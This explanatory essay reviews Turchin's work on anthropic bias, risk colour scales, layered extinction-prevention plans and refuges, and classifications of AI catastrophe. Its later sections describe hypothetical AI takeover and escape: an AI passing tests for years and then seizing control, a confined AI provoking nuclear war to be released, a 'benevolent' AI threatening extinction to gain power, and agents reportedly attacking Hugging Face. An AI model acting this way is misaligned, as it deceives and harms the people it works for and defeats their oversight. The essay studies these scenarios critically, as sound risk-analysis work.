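Turchin had already answered a related objection, which Stuart Armstrong raised in a comment on one of his blog posts. If 100 planets never suffer disasters and another 100 suffer so many that only one produces a civilisation, an observer who doesn't know which kind of planet he is on is 100 times more likely to be on a safe one. This reasoning relies on the self-indication assumption, the principle that one should favour possibilities in which more observers exist.

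*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022), a preprint with two anonymous co-authors, gives three reasons why some of the bias remains. First, all habitable planets may be dangerous to some degree, since impacts may have brought the Earth its water and made room for mammals. Second, the conditions that favour life may also bring danger. For example, closely packed stars may help life to spread but also disturb one another's comets. Third, dangerous planets may be far more common than safe ones. If there were 10,000 planets with a 1 per cent chance of survival and 10 perfectly safe ones, 100 of the dangerous planets would have observers, and most observers would live on them.

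The arithmetic is correct, but it supports Thomas on the main point. Dangerous planets outnumbered safe ones by 1,000 to 1 at the start and by only 10 to 1 among the survivors, so survival was strong evidence of safety. Danger remained likely only because Turchin had assumed so many dangerous planets, and he says there are no data on the real proportions. One computer model of many Earth-like planets did find that chance played a large part in keeping them habitable. Turchin concedes that the self-indication assumption rules out the extreme cases, such as a vacuum that collapses every 10,000 years, and may leave a bias as small as a factor of ten.

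Turchin also responded to a team who argued that if people capable of studying their past have existed for thousands of years, their survival over that time is informative. He said that only people who understand this kind of argument should count as observers, and that they have existed for about 50 years. This is hard to accept, because the likelihood of a volcanic eruption can't depend on when philosophers started writing about such arguments.

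### Overdue disasters and a fragile Earth

Even if the bias is real, Turchin doesn't think it makes natural extinction likely soon. In *A Pin and a Balloon* he imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has a 50 per cent chance of exploding in every 100 million years. The odds against the planet lasting 4.5 billion years would be about 35 trillion to 1. But people on a planet that had survived that long would still have an even chance of surviving another 100 million years, which is plenty of time to settle other planets.

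He worries that human interference will set off a disaster that is long overdue. People can't tell from the past that it is overdue, so they overestimate how far they can safely interfere. He calls this problem "anthropic fragility." An overinflated balloon may burst if someone adds more air or pricks it with a pin. Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere is like adding air, and sending a probe to melt its way to the core is like using the pin.

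The reactor is a poor illustration of this. If it explodes at random, its chance of exploding next year is the same however long it has lasted, so it is never overdue. A disaster can be overdue only if some strain builds up, as it does in a balloon, and survival alone doesn't show whether that has happened. A LessWrong reader contrasted a plane full of holes, which may fly well enough and then break up on landing, with a tank that every shell has missed, which is as sound as any other tank. Turchin agreed that fragility depends on the mechanism. He sees none in the case of gamma-ray bursts, which people can't affect, but he does see it for supervolcanoes, the vacuum and the climate.

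Turchin's main example is the climate. One simulation suggests that a planet like the Earth has a second fairly stable state, a "moist greenhouse" with an average temperature of 57°C, compared with about 15°C now. The Earth has been 15°C warmer than today without tipping into it, so the threshold would seem to lie somewhere between 15°C and 45°C of warming. Turchin divides both numbers by ten to allow for fragility and gets 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which the world could reach this century. No climate model supports the division. The published estimates he cites put the danger level of carbon dioxide at 3,360 parts per million or more, while the worst standard scenario reaches about 1,000 by 2100.

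He still wants research into emergency cooling. He thinks the only method that would work at short notice is using nuclear weapons to set fire to the northern forests or trigger volcanic eruptions. This would itself be a global catastrophe, so justifying it would take far better evidence than an estimate made by dividing by ten.

His better argument, which needs no theory about observers, is that the past may be a poor guide because conditions have changed. In earlier warm periods the Sun was dimmer and there was probably less frozen methane under the sea, and carbon dioxide levels are now rising at an unprecedented speed. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) applies the same reasoning to civilisation. Given 200,000 years of human survival, a standard formula for things that have never yet failed puts the risk of extinction at about 0.2 per cent per thousand years. But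 for nearly all that time people had no cities, power grids or world trade to lose, so their survival is weak evidence of whether modern civilisation would get through a large eruption, even if the record is free of bias.

### A colour scale for risks

These disputes are one reason Turchin and David Denkenberger preferred colours to bare probabilities. Denkenberger, then at Tennessee State University, studies how to feed people after a global crop failure. The two also objected that most existing estimates are far more precise than the evidence supports, and that a probability doesn't show when a danger will come, how it affects other dangers or whether anyone can prevent it. The Sun will almost certainly swell into a red giant, for example, but nobody needs to spend money on that now.

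Turchin and Denkenberger first published their scale in January 2018. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which gives an asteroid one of five colours according to its chance of hitting the Earth and the energy of the impact. Their scale has six colours and applies each to a whole class of danger, such as all asteroids, known and unknown. They matched the colours to the risk researchers Tonn and Stiefel's ranking of government responses.

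| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Example | Matching response |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcano | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
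| Red | 10–100% | Loss of control over AI | Rationing and sweeping state controls |
| Purple | Imminent | A larger Cuban missile crisis | Extreme war footing |

The ranges are wide on purpose. The paper argues that an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25 per cent chance. But on its own scale, 5 per cent is orange and 25 per cent is red, and the two levels call for very different responses.

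AI is the only single danger that the paper rates red. According to the paper, it would be purple if people could be sure that powerful AI was coming within a century and would probably turn out badly. But a second chart in the paper puts AI that does not share human goals at between 1 and 10 per cent, which is the orange range. The two ratings can be reconciled because the rules allow a higher colour for a disaster worse than human extinction, and the chart lists AI among those that would destroy all life on Earth. Even so, a minister who looks up what "red" means will find a figure of at least 10 per cent.

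The colours depend heavily on guesses, as the example of nuclear war shows. The authors put the chance of a war that destroys civilisation this century at very roughly 10 per cent, and assume that one collapse in ten would end in an existential catastrophe. The resulting risk is 1 per cent, which is orange. They also quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who estimated that a severe nuclear winter would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. With his figures the risk is at most 0.001 per cent, which makes nuclear war green, like asteroids.

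## Layered plans for preventing human extinction

Turchin began collecting remedies for extinction risks on a one-page chart in 2014 and kept revising it until 2017. *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2014) arranges them under four plans. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, Plan C is to leave information about humanity in case nobody survives, and Plan D is a set of improbable hopes. Turchin also included "bad plans", which he thinks would make things worse.

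The chart is also arranged by time, from research and preparation to defences that use present technology (2025 to 2050) and then defences that use future technology (2050 to 2100). If everything worked, civilisation would reach what Turchin calls indestructibility, with almost no chance of a global catastrophe.

### What makes a plan layered

In a layered plan, each set of measures takes effect if the one before it fails, whereas an unordered list of remedies gives no guidance on what to do when one fails. Turchin took the idea of layered plans from nuclear safety engineering and illustrates it with nuclear war: Plan A is to prevent the war, Plan B is to stop the missiles with a shield, and Plan C is to survive in shelters.

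Reactor engineers practise a stricter form of defence in depth. A typical reactor has metal cladding around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a concrete building around the vessel. All three are in place from the first day, and designers try to make sure that no single fault can break more than one of them. Turchin describes his plans as a multilevel defence, but he doesn't check whether a single cause could defeat several levels. Each level also protects fewer people than the one before. Plan A would save everyone, Plan B might save a few hundred people, and Plan C would save nobody now alive.

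He puts the measures closest to the cause of a disaster first, because people who start there can still fall back on the others. He admits this order can be awkward. For global warming, Plan A is to cut emissions and Plan B is to remove carbon from the air. Plan B may be easier, since it needs fewer countries to agree, but adopting it would discourage countries from cutting emissions.

### Plan A: prevent the catastrophe

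On Turchin's account, a man-made catastrophe happens when a dangerous technology reaches a dangerous person, who may be a terrorist or just a programmer who overestimates his control of an AI. Keeping the two apart gets harder as technology becomes cheaper and more powerful. Most of Plan A therefore consists of monitoring and control:

- **A1, peaceful integration.** Governments would ban some technologies, give the United Nations authority over extinction risks and set up an "x-risk police" for emergencies. Citizens would also keep watch, through whistle-blowers, professionals who check one another's work, and prizes for identifying a risk.
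- **A2, world takeover.** A superintelligent AI with goals that suit humanity would prevent all the other dangers. Alternatively, a world government would come to power through a war or a superweapon, an option that Turchin marks "bad plan?".
- **A3, measures that need no global authority.** These include quarantine, rapid vaccine production and slowing down transport so that a disaster spreads less quickly. Turchin also lists creating AI soon, again with the label "bad plan?".

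Turchin concedes that all the versions lead to almost the same result, a global control system that combines AI with mass surveillance. They differ mainly in who runs it, and he thinks the struggle for control could itself start a world war. He prefers to begin with public awareness and international cooperation, move on to a democratic "super UN", and later equip it with a limited AI for surveillance and prediction.

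*Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, warns of "response risk", the danger that researchers will recommend remedies that do more harm than good. Permanent worldwide surveillance is an obvious candidate for such a remedy. Turchin says that anyone assessing a plan should count the new dangers it creates, but he doesn't work out whether his preferred version would pass that test.

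### Plans B, C and D, and the bad plans

Plan B has three branches. People could make civilisation more resilient, for example by storing food, seeds and machinery. They could settle space, starting with a colony of 100 to 1,000 people on the Moon or Mars. Or trained crews could take turns sheltering in bunkers, converted submarines and remote islands.

Under Plan C, people would bury time capsules with long-lasting discs, or protect mammals and other wildlife so that intelligence could evolve again. Plan D includes asking aliens for help and living interesting lives so that, if the world is a simulation, nobody switches it off. It also includes quantum immortality, the idea that at least one observer always survives in some branch of reality.

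The bad plans include depopulation, limits on human intelligence to prevent dangerous science, a ban on research into extinction, and reliance on positive thinking, with the advice "Start partying now". Another is to choose how humanity goes extinct. Turchin suggests that a hostile AI might be preferable to a pandemic, because it might preserve a memory of humanity and some human values.

Turchin doesn't clearly separate good plans from bad ones. He puts technology bans in Plan A1 but lists giving up dangerous science as a bad plan. He includes a small catastrophe that unites humanity in Plan A2, in the row he marks as doubtful, but lists a small catastrophe that prevents a larger one as a bad plan. The differences may be real, but he doesn't state a rule for telling good plans from bad.

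### How the roadmap changed

In *Roadmap*, Turchin (2015) offered LessWrong readers $50 for each new way to prevent extinction, up to $500. He funded the prizes by selling art and soon reported that he had spent twice that amount. The wider appeal for ideas added 21 entries to the chart, mostly on decentralised monitoring. One reader proposed obstructing dangerous research with paperwork, and the later chart includes "piles of bureaucracy".

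Some readers objected to the design. Two of them wanted to see which plan dealt with which danger. Turchin agreed that this might need another map, and in 2018 he partly answered them by saying that international control suits nuclear weapons and asteroids, while space colonies protect against asteroids but hardly against AI. Another reader complained that parts of Plan A, such as mining other planets, were merely nice to have. Turchin said he had added mining for people who worry about running out of resources, but that he didn't believe in it himself without nanotechnology.

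The same reader advised against giving dates, because AI might arrive much earlier or later than Turchin expected and change everything else. Turchin accepted the point, but the later chart still has broad date ranges. As with his map of dangers, an early AI would disrupt the timetable, because the defences in the final column would come too late.

Readers also disagreed about what counted as prevention. One suggested small biology groups around the world to teach the public safe methods. Another replied that if anybody could engineer a pandemic in a garage, no amount of education would be enough. Turchin offered a prize for the suggestion of biology groups, although it would give more people access to more dangerous technology, something to avoid under his own theory.

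Between 2015 and 2017 he moved resilience and space colonies from Plan A to Plan B. This was an improvement, because a food store or a city on Mars doesn't prevent a catastrophe. By 2018, messages to aliens had moved from Plan C to Plan D. In 2015 he had called them dangerous and said people should send them only if everything else failed.

His probability estimates also changed. In 2015 he gave international control, decentralised monitoring and friendly AI each a 10 per cent chance of success. In 2018 he gave 10 per cent to "some version of Plan A". If the three earlier chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 27 per cent, so either he had become more pessimistic or the figures are rough orders of magnitude.

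### When one plan gives way to the next

Turchin recommends preparing all the plans at the same time but carrying them out one by one, switching to Plan B as soon as Plan A appears to be failing. He doesn't say what would count as failing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a disease with a long incubation period could reach a refuge before anyone detected it, so a refuge against such a disease has to keep a crew in isolation all the time.

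People would have to carry out Plan C before Plan B failed, because afterward nobody would be left to bury the discs. They would have to finish the archive and staff the refuges while Plan A still seemed to be working, so that in an emergency they would only need to close the refuge doors.

Most of the plans are compatible in their early stages, though they compete for money. The serious exception is friendly AI, which Turchin, like Yudkowsky, thinks people would have to get right on the first attempt. A failure in the most ambitious version of Plan A could therefore destroy Plan B as well, which undermines Turchin's reason for putting Plan A first.

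### Submarines as refuges

In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) proposed that a refuge should be able to function without the Earth's surface. A nuclear submarine comes close. It makes its own oxygen and fresh water, it can hide, and the sea cools its reactor, whereas a bunker gets hotter with depth.

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, which Turchin wrote in 2017 with Green of Santa Clara University in California, describes what it would take to convert a nuclear submarine into a refuge. They chose the American Ohio class, which the navy planned to start retiring in 2029. Each Ohio carries 155 people and 24 missiles weighing 59 tons apiece. Replacing the missiles would make room for 1,416 tons of supplies, enough for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. Turchin and Green suggest an international crew,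 yellow paint and perhaps the UN flag.

They give rough costs for a series of steps:

| Step | Cost | Time without help from the surface | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines | Nothing | 3–4 months | Now |
| The same, with seeds, books, tools and more women in the crew | $1–100 million | 4 months | 2020 |
| One old submarine, refitted | About $1 billion | 6 months | 2025 |
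| One new submarine, built as a refuge | $2 billion | 2 years or more | 2030 |
| One "ark" for 2,000 to 5,000 people | $20 billion | 10–100 years | 2040 |
| Ten refuge submarines | $100 billion | 2 years or more | 2040 |
| Ten refuge submarines, each with a port island | $200 billion | 50 years | 2040–2050 |

The figures are loose, and elsewhere the paper puts the cost of the ark at up to $100 billion. The refitted submarine has room for five years of supplies, but the authors say it could operate independently for only six months. The longest known dive lasted about three months, and they think a submarine could last at most five years without an overhaul in port.

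Turchin and Green put the chance that such a refuge would save humanity at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the disaster. Most disasters would be either too small to require a submarine or too large for one to help. Using asteroids as a rough guide, they calculate that about 97 per cent of impacts would be too small, 3 per cent would be the right size and 0.1 per cent would be too large. But they put the chance of a large impact in the next century below 0.01 per cent. Engineered diseases and AI may not follow the same pattern as asteroids.

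The crew would then have to start again on land. Genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas, so a crew of 155 might be enough, though an accident could easily leave too few. Even in the best case, Turchin and Green expect only a few thousand people after a century and about a million after nearly three centuries.

They recommend the cheap early steps and doubt the expensive ones are worthwhile, since new dangers could make a submarine obsolete before it was finished. Even $1 billion would be hard to raise. Sentinel, a planned asteroid-hunting telescope, was attracting between $1 million and $3 million a year towards a goal of $450 million.

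### Islands as refuges

Islands are cheaper because many already have people, harbours and food. Island quarantine has also worked before, when New Caledonia and American Samoa used it to avoid any deaths from the 1918 influenza. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green looked for remote, fertile and geologically stable islands with between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants, a harbour and high ground. They listed 15 candidates from about a million islands in the world.

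One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the return voyage takes 28 days. Kerguelen has no airport, but it has deep harbours, mountains over 1,000 metres high, about 3,000 sheep and a research station with some 45 people. It has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build ships and leave. They propose bringing in tree seeds and windbreaks.

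*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* ranks whole countries by their ability to come through a pandemic. Australia scores 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. The choice between these countries and Kerguelen depends partly on whether a refuge is meant only to keep the species alive, which Kerguelen might do, or also to preserve universities, factories and hospitals, which Australia could do. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, whose 14 authors include Baum, Armstrong, Turchin and Yampolskiy, lists these as separate aims. If a strict border can keep a pandemic out, the large islands seem the better choice because they would need far less rebuilding afterwards.

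Islands protect people poorly from short, violent disasters such as nuclear war, and submarines can't stay at sea indefinitely. Turchin and Green therefore recommend combining them: the submarine would survive the initial disaster, then dock at an island with a bunker and supplies. The design is sensible but covers only a narrow range of disasters. Turchin has estimated that the share of disasters people could survive on islands is probably less than 1 per cent.

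### A record on the Moon

If every refuge failed, another intelligent species might still evolve on Earth. In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) suggest that this could take about 100 million years, out of the 600 million or so that complex life has left. They want that species to find human DNA, along with enough recordings of human life and child-rearing to recreate people and their culture.

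They chose the Moon because its surface changes much more slowly than the Earth's. The archive would lie underground near one of the poles. A large geometric figure, made of small craters or trenches, would point to it, so that astronomers could find it early in their civilisation's development. To keep costs down, the discs could travel as extra cargo on landers already going to the Moon.

Data is much easier to preserve than bodies. A commercial disc that holds 100 gigabytes costs about $20, but its makers claim a life of only 1,000 years. Researchers have engraved quartz that should last billions of years, though at the time they had recorded only a short text. According to the paper's calculation, preserving bodies would require cold that slows chemical decay about 50 trillion times, reducing 100 million years of decay to about a minute's worth.

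Turchin and Denkenberger describe the scheme as a trade between civilisations that can never communicate. The later one would learn how humanity died out, which might help it avoid the same fate, and in return it would bring people back to life. They admit that it could read the archive and do nothing, and nobody would be left to enforce the bargain. They also leave out the effects of observation selection, a subject Turchin had written about extensively, because these would only lower the chance of success.

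Other people want a lunar archive for human survivors. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) argues that survivors who knew exactly how a disaster unfolded would take such risks more seriously than people do now. Turchin and Denkenberger had criticised an earlier scheme to send data back from the Moon by radio, arguing that if radio receivers survived on Earth, stored data could survive there too. That objection is strong unless a disaster destroys archives but spares receivers.

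The founders of the Arch Mission told Scientific American that they planned to land a giant library on the Moon that would be there "forever". Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* reports that the Odysseus lander carried a data storage unit to the Moon in February 2024 to test the concept, and that the lander touched down on its side.

### How much the backups add

An example with invented numbers shows how the layers combine. Suppose that a catastrophe is certain unless one of the plans works. Plan A fails with probability 0.2, and if the earlier plans have failed, B fails with probability 0.9, C with 0.95 and D with 0.99. The chance of losing everything is

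0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.17

Plan A cuts the chance of losing everything from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. The other three plans together cut it only to 17 per cent, and a slightly better Plan A would achieve the same.

Turchin's own figures are much bleaker. If a catastrophe were otherwise inevitable, he thinks Plan A alone would have a 10 per cent chance of preventing it, Plan B alone 1 per cent, and Plan C alone less than 0.01 per cent. Together they would still have about an 89 per cent chance of failing, and Plan A would provide more than nine-tenths of the protection.

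On these figures, Plan B has a tenth of Plan A's effect, so it would still be better value if it cost less than a tenth as much. A few tons of seeds and books on a submarine might well cost that little. Turchin says the plans should be judged by how much they reduce risk per dollar, but he never ranks them that way. He says they are already in order of expected value, but also that some versions of Plan B may be more cost-effective than Plan A. He also admits that the overall plan "has no agent". Nobody is in charge of humanity's budget, so each government or billionaire will fund whichever part appeals to them.

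### When one cause defeats every layer

The later plans' chances of working depend on what made Plan A fail, but the sum does not account for this. For example, Turchin and Green accept that a hostile superintelligence could always defeat submarines. They suggest that small groups might survive for a while on islands because hunting them down would take the AI more effort than it was worth, though it might later decide otherwise. A colony on Mars would be little safer, since an AI can travel over communication links.

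The Moon archive would probably fail too. It depends on another species evolving on Earth after a disaster has killed everyone, but an AI that had taken over the planet could prevent this or dig up the archive itself. Of the hopes in Plan D, only metaphysical ones such as quantum immortality would be as likely to work as before.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hostile AI causes half of Plan A's failures and that no backup works against it. The chance of losing everything rises from about 17 to 18.5 per cent, and the three backups together now remove only 1.5 percentage points of risk. If AI caused all the failures, the backups would remove no risk. Turchin considers AI the greatest risk, so this is a serious problem for his scheme.

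The refuges make more sense as protection against particular disasters. In 2015 a LessWrong reader argued that nobody had the resources to prepare for everything, and that people should focus on the most likely catastrophes. Turchin agreed and replied that people could build refuges against disease and nuclear war but not against AI or nanotechnology, and that disease should come first.

### False comfort

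Backups can also weaken Plan A by making people feel safer than they are. Turchin sees this danger in plans to remove carbon from the air, and it applies to refuges too. Some billionaires have reportedly built shelters in New Zealand. If the people with the most influence over governments expect to survive a catastrophe, they have less reason to push to prevent it.

Turchin and Green hope for the opposite effect. They think wealthy people who want to save themselves could pay for shelters that also protect others, and that publicity for these projects might draw attention to prevention. They offer no evidence that publicity would do this, and private bunkers are a poor example for promoting the idea because an owner who arrives by plane may bring the disease with him.

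## Classifications of AI catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe without a hostile superintelligence. People could use a weak AI as a weapon, a well-meant system could contain an error, or several harmless systems could produce a disaster together. Turchin posted a map of such failures on LessWrong in July 2015. Yampolskiy cited the map that November in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) and thanked Turchin for comments on a draft. Turchin and Denkenberger presented a longer scheme in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and thanked Yampolskiy for his ideas.

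### Sorting by cause and timing

Yampolskiy distinguished four ways an AI can become dangerous: people make it dangerous on purpose, people make a mistake, something in its surroundings affects it, or it changes itself. He then divided each by whether the danger arises before or after people start using the system.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds robot soldiers, or a saboteur alters the code | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it causes cancer |
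| By mistake | Programmers give the system goals that ignore human safety | The system misunderstands a command, or obeys a foolish one |
| Environment | Somebody runs an AI found in a signal from another civilisation | A cosmic ray flips the one bit of memory that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | A simple AI improves itself and develops its own goals along the way | A superhuman AI passes every test for years and then takes over |

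Turchin had already described the danger of a signal from space in his argument about SETI. Yampolskiy accepted that a cosmic ray was very unlikely to hit the wrong bit, but thought designers should guard against it because the probability isn't zero. They could do so with little effort by storing the bit in several places.

He acknowledged that the categories in his table overlap. A fault can enter at both stages, and most problems fit more than one box, so he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. Deployment means very little for an AI that keeps rewriting itself, so he divided the last row by whether the AI has already passed human ability.

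Yampolskiy's main argument is that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind, because its designers can deliberately include every flaw that others include by accident. He adds that critics often dismiss accidental dangers because these depend on how people build future AIs, and that this objection does not apply to an AI built to do harm.

The argument about flaws shows that the worst deliberate case is at least as bad as the worst accident, but not that deliberate harm is more likely. Very few people want to kill everyone, whereas all programmers make mistakes. A malevolent designer with a specific aim, such as ruling the world, would also have to make a powerful AI stick to the goals it was given, just as well-meaning designers do. Someone who only wanted destruction would have an easier task.

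Yampolskiy thought little could be done about deliberate harm once AIs were widespread, or before governments made it a crime to create a malevolent AI. He also recognized that such a law would be hard to write, because most of the purposely dangerous systems he described were military, and someone would have to distinguish effective weapons from malevolent AIs.

### Sorting by power and agency

Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI dangers by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause the harm. Because AI power tends to grow with time, the first criterion indicates how long people have to prepare. The second indicates whom to restrain: scientists, governments, society as a whole or the AI itself.

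They adopted Torres's division of human causes into "errors" and "terrors", meaning accidents and attacks by people who want to kill everyone. They added people who knowingly take a small risk of disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist who runs a dangerous experiment to become famous. Other columns of their table cover an AI's own faults, a mismatch between its goals and human values, and the interaction of several agents. One column covers the absence of AI, because without a powerful AI people might fail to control other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

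The paper covers only disasters that would end civilisation or kill everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger say they will leave out unemployment, but their table includes "AI-driven unemployment", apparently because they think people without useful work might slowly die out.

The rows follow Yudkowsky and Bostrom's account of self-improving AI. Before self-improvement begins there is only narrow AI, which is good at some tasks and has no general intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger give many scenarios at this level, including these:

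- A computer virus with some command of language writes a convincing email to each victim, adapts itself to many kinds of machine, and attacks hardware that can hurt people, such as cars and aircraft.
- Terrorists use narrow AI to help them create several diseases at once.
- A virus that extorts money uses its income to pay people to improve it.
- AI-designed entertainment and drugs become so absorbing that people stop having children.

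The two left out some possible targets to avoid giving terrorists ideas, a worry Turchin also had about his general map of extinction risks. They concede that a virus affecting only one kind of system probably wouldn't cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer, and antivirus companies might be ready if the threat grew slowly.

The next level is "young AI", which can improve itself and is somewhat more capable than people but can't yet overpower them. It has to act quickly, because its owners might switch it off or a rival might overtake it. Whatever its long-term goals, it first needs safety and power. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that an AI built to make paperclips and a truly benevolent one would behave almost identically at this stage.

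For example, a young AI that was still confined might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators would release it to help them fight. After escaping, it might kill everyone to stop other teams from building a rival, or build a doomsday weapon and demand control of the world.

How much of a hurry the AI would be in depends on how close its competitors are. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that about 100 teams are working on general AI and that all will succeed within two years of one another, at even intervals, or about seven days apart (730 divided by 100). An AI needs time to test each new version of itself, so a week might not be enough to gain a decisive lead, and several AIs might then take off together and fight. But Turchin and Denkenberger also say that there are only around ten main players, which would be 73 days apart over the same two years. They give no evidence for the two-year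 figure either.

One class of catastrophe occurs after a mature AI has taken control of the Earth. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that uses everything, including human bodies, as material for paperclips. Turchin and Denkenberger add an AI whose goals don't involve people and which builds a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, leaving the Earth in shadow. Another AI is told to make people happy and to measure its success in smiles, so it covers the universe with printed smiles.

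A mature AI could also stop working after people had come to depend on it for everything. The cause might be a fault in its hardware or in code it had rewritten, or distant parts of it might rebel. It might also run into a philosophical problem it couldn't solve, for example by concluding that no goal follows from the facts and that its own goals are therefore arbitrary.

To support this, Turchin and Denkenberger cite Alan Turing's halting problem and say that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Turing proved only that no single method can decide the question for every program. People can still prove that particular programs will or won't stop. An AI that ran the world would probably be far too complicated for such a proof, but that doesn't follow from Turing's theorem. Turchin and Denkenberger consider late halting unlikely anyway. They expect the danger to peak between the first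 self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power.

### What was new in 2018

Turchin and Denkenberger list three dangers as "new or underexplored": bioterrorists' use of narrow AI, threats from young AI, and the halting of a late-stage AI. They say that treating young AI as a separate stage is also new, and they think war between AIs has been neglected because most researchers expected a single winner.

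They also give three reasons an escaped AI might kill everyone, which they describe as novel. It might do so to remove the threat from people, to prevent rival AIs, or to make the world simpler and easier to predict. Yampolskiy had listed all three in 2015, citing Turchin's map. Turchin may well have been the first to think of them, but they were not new in 2018.

### What each scheme leaves out

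Yampolskiy's table sorts AI risks by their source, while Turchin and Denkenberger's sorts them by how powerful the AI is at the time, though Turchin and Denkenberger describe his table as similar to theirs with "lower resolution". Yampolskiy files a flipped bit under the environment because the fault comes from outside the system. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss it among the failures of a mature AI, when the damage would be greatest. An engineer trying to prevent the fault needs to know its source, but a government deciding what to prepare for first needs to know how powerful the AI would be when it happens.

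Yampolskiy's table does not account for the severity of the harm. Its last box includes both a superhuman AI that takes over the world and IBM's question-answering system Watson, which learned to swear from bad data. He leaves out harm from the absence of AI and says little about the governments and companies around AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger leave probabilities to future work, so their classification doesn't show whether an accident with military robots is more likely than an AI having a philosophical crisis. They call AI "millions of times more powerful than nuclear weapons" without any calculation. Their levels also fit some systems badly. The text discusses human-level AI that can't improve itself along with narrow AI, but the table lists human-level AI as a kind of young AI. This matters because the human-level group includes general systems built from existing methods, mainly neural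 networks, and today's chatbots fit that description better than either narrow or young AI.

### Three hard cases

**People use a narrow AI to cause mass harm.** *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024), a database of published AI risks maintained largely at MIT, mentions a small pharmaceutical company that used generative AI in 2022 to design 40,000 chemical nerve agents in less than six hours. If terrorists did this with software made for medicine, Yampolskiy would class it as deliberate harm after deployment. That is correct, but he classifies AIs by how they became dangerous, and this software wouldn't have changed. Turchin and Denkenberger would class it as human terror with narrow AI. Their answer is more useful because it directs attention to the people. Giving the software better goals would not help, because it has no goals of its own.

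**An arms race could cause a catastrophe even if no single system misbehaves.** If two countries have swarms of armed drones, and drones that fire without waiting for a human decision defeat drones that wait, each country will remove the human from the decision whatever the other does. A false alarm could then start a war even though every drone did what its owner wanted.

Slattery and colleagues describe a harmless version of the same problem. Driving models trained on American and on Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5 per cent of scenarios, although all had learned to clear the road.

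Yampolskiy does say that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each one is safe, but he is discussing self-improving AI, and the drones don't need to be able to improve themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger handle the case much better. They include a column for many agents, discuss a race to build drone swarms, and point out that regulating one participant won't stop a race. Elsewhere, though, they write that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on that contributor. This is reasonable advice after a car crash, but an arms race has no main contributor.

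In July 2026, according to OpenAI, AI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Yampolskiy doesn't define deployment, so the attack could fall before or after it in his scheme, depending on whether the word means release to customers or any contact with the outside world. The cause could be a mistake by the people who ran the test or the independent behaviour of the agents.

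Turchin and Denkenberger treat an AI that escapes confinement as a young AI that is improving itself and fighting for survival, but agents can break out of a test without doing either. In their table, the attack could go under human error, the AI's own agency or the interaction of several agents. They accept that real accidents, such as the Chernobyl disaster, usually combine failures at several levels. It would therefore be better to let an event go in several categories, but neither scheme allows this.

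### Whether many scenarios need many solutions

Turchin and Denkenberger count several dozen scenarios and conclude that no single solution can cover them all. The number of scenarios doesn't prove this, because one measure can work against many of them, as a sprinkler system works against most house fires regardless of how they start. The count also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided, since an AI that makes paperclips and one that makes postage stamps could be two scenarios or one.

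A critic could go further and say that most of the scenarios have one cause, an AI with the wrong goals. Alignment is the attempt to give an AI goals that fit human values. If it succeeded, the AI would not turn people into paperclips, kill them to escape or darken the Sun. On this view, most of the young and mature levels describe one problem at different times, and solving it once would be enough.

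Turchin and Denkenberger have several replies to this. The best one is about narrow AI, whose effects depend mainly on the people who use it. A virus that does what a terrorist wants is aligned with the terrorist, and research on making a superintelligence benevolent would not stop it. Such attacks could also come years before anybody built a superintelligence, so even a perfect method of alignment might arrive too late.

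Their reply about young AI is weaker. They argue that even a benevolent AI might threaten humanity with extinction in order to gain power, if it expected enough good to come of winning. It might do so even if it had to carry out the threat in 99 per cent of cases. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the threat is worthwhile on the AI's own reckoning if

0.01 × G > 0.99 × L

where G is the value it puts on winning and L is the value it puts on what extinction would destroy. G would have to be more than 99 times L. An AI that hopes to fill the galaxy with happy beings might well reckon like this, but few people would call it aligned with human values. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves say that such cases may count as failures of friendliness, which is what their critic would say too.

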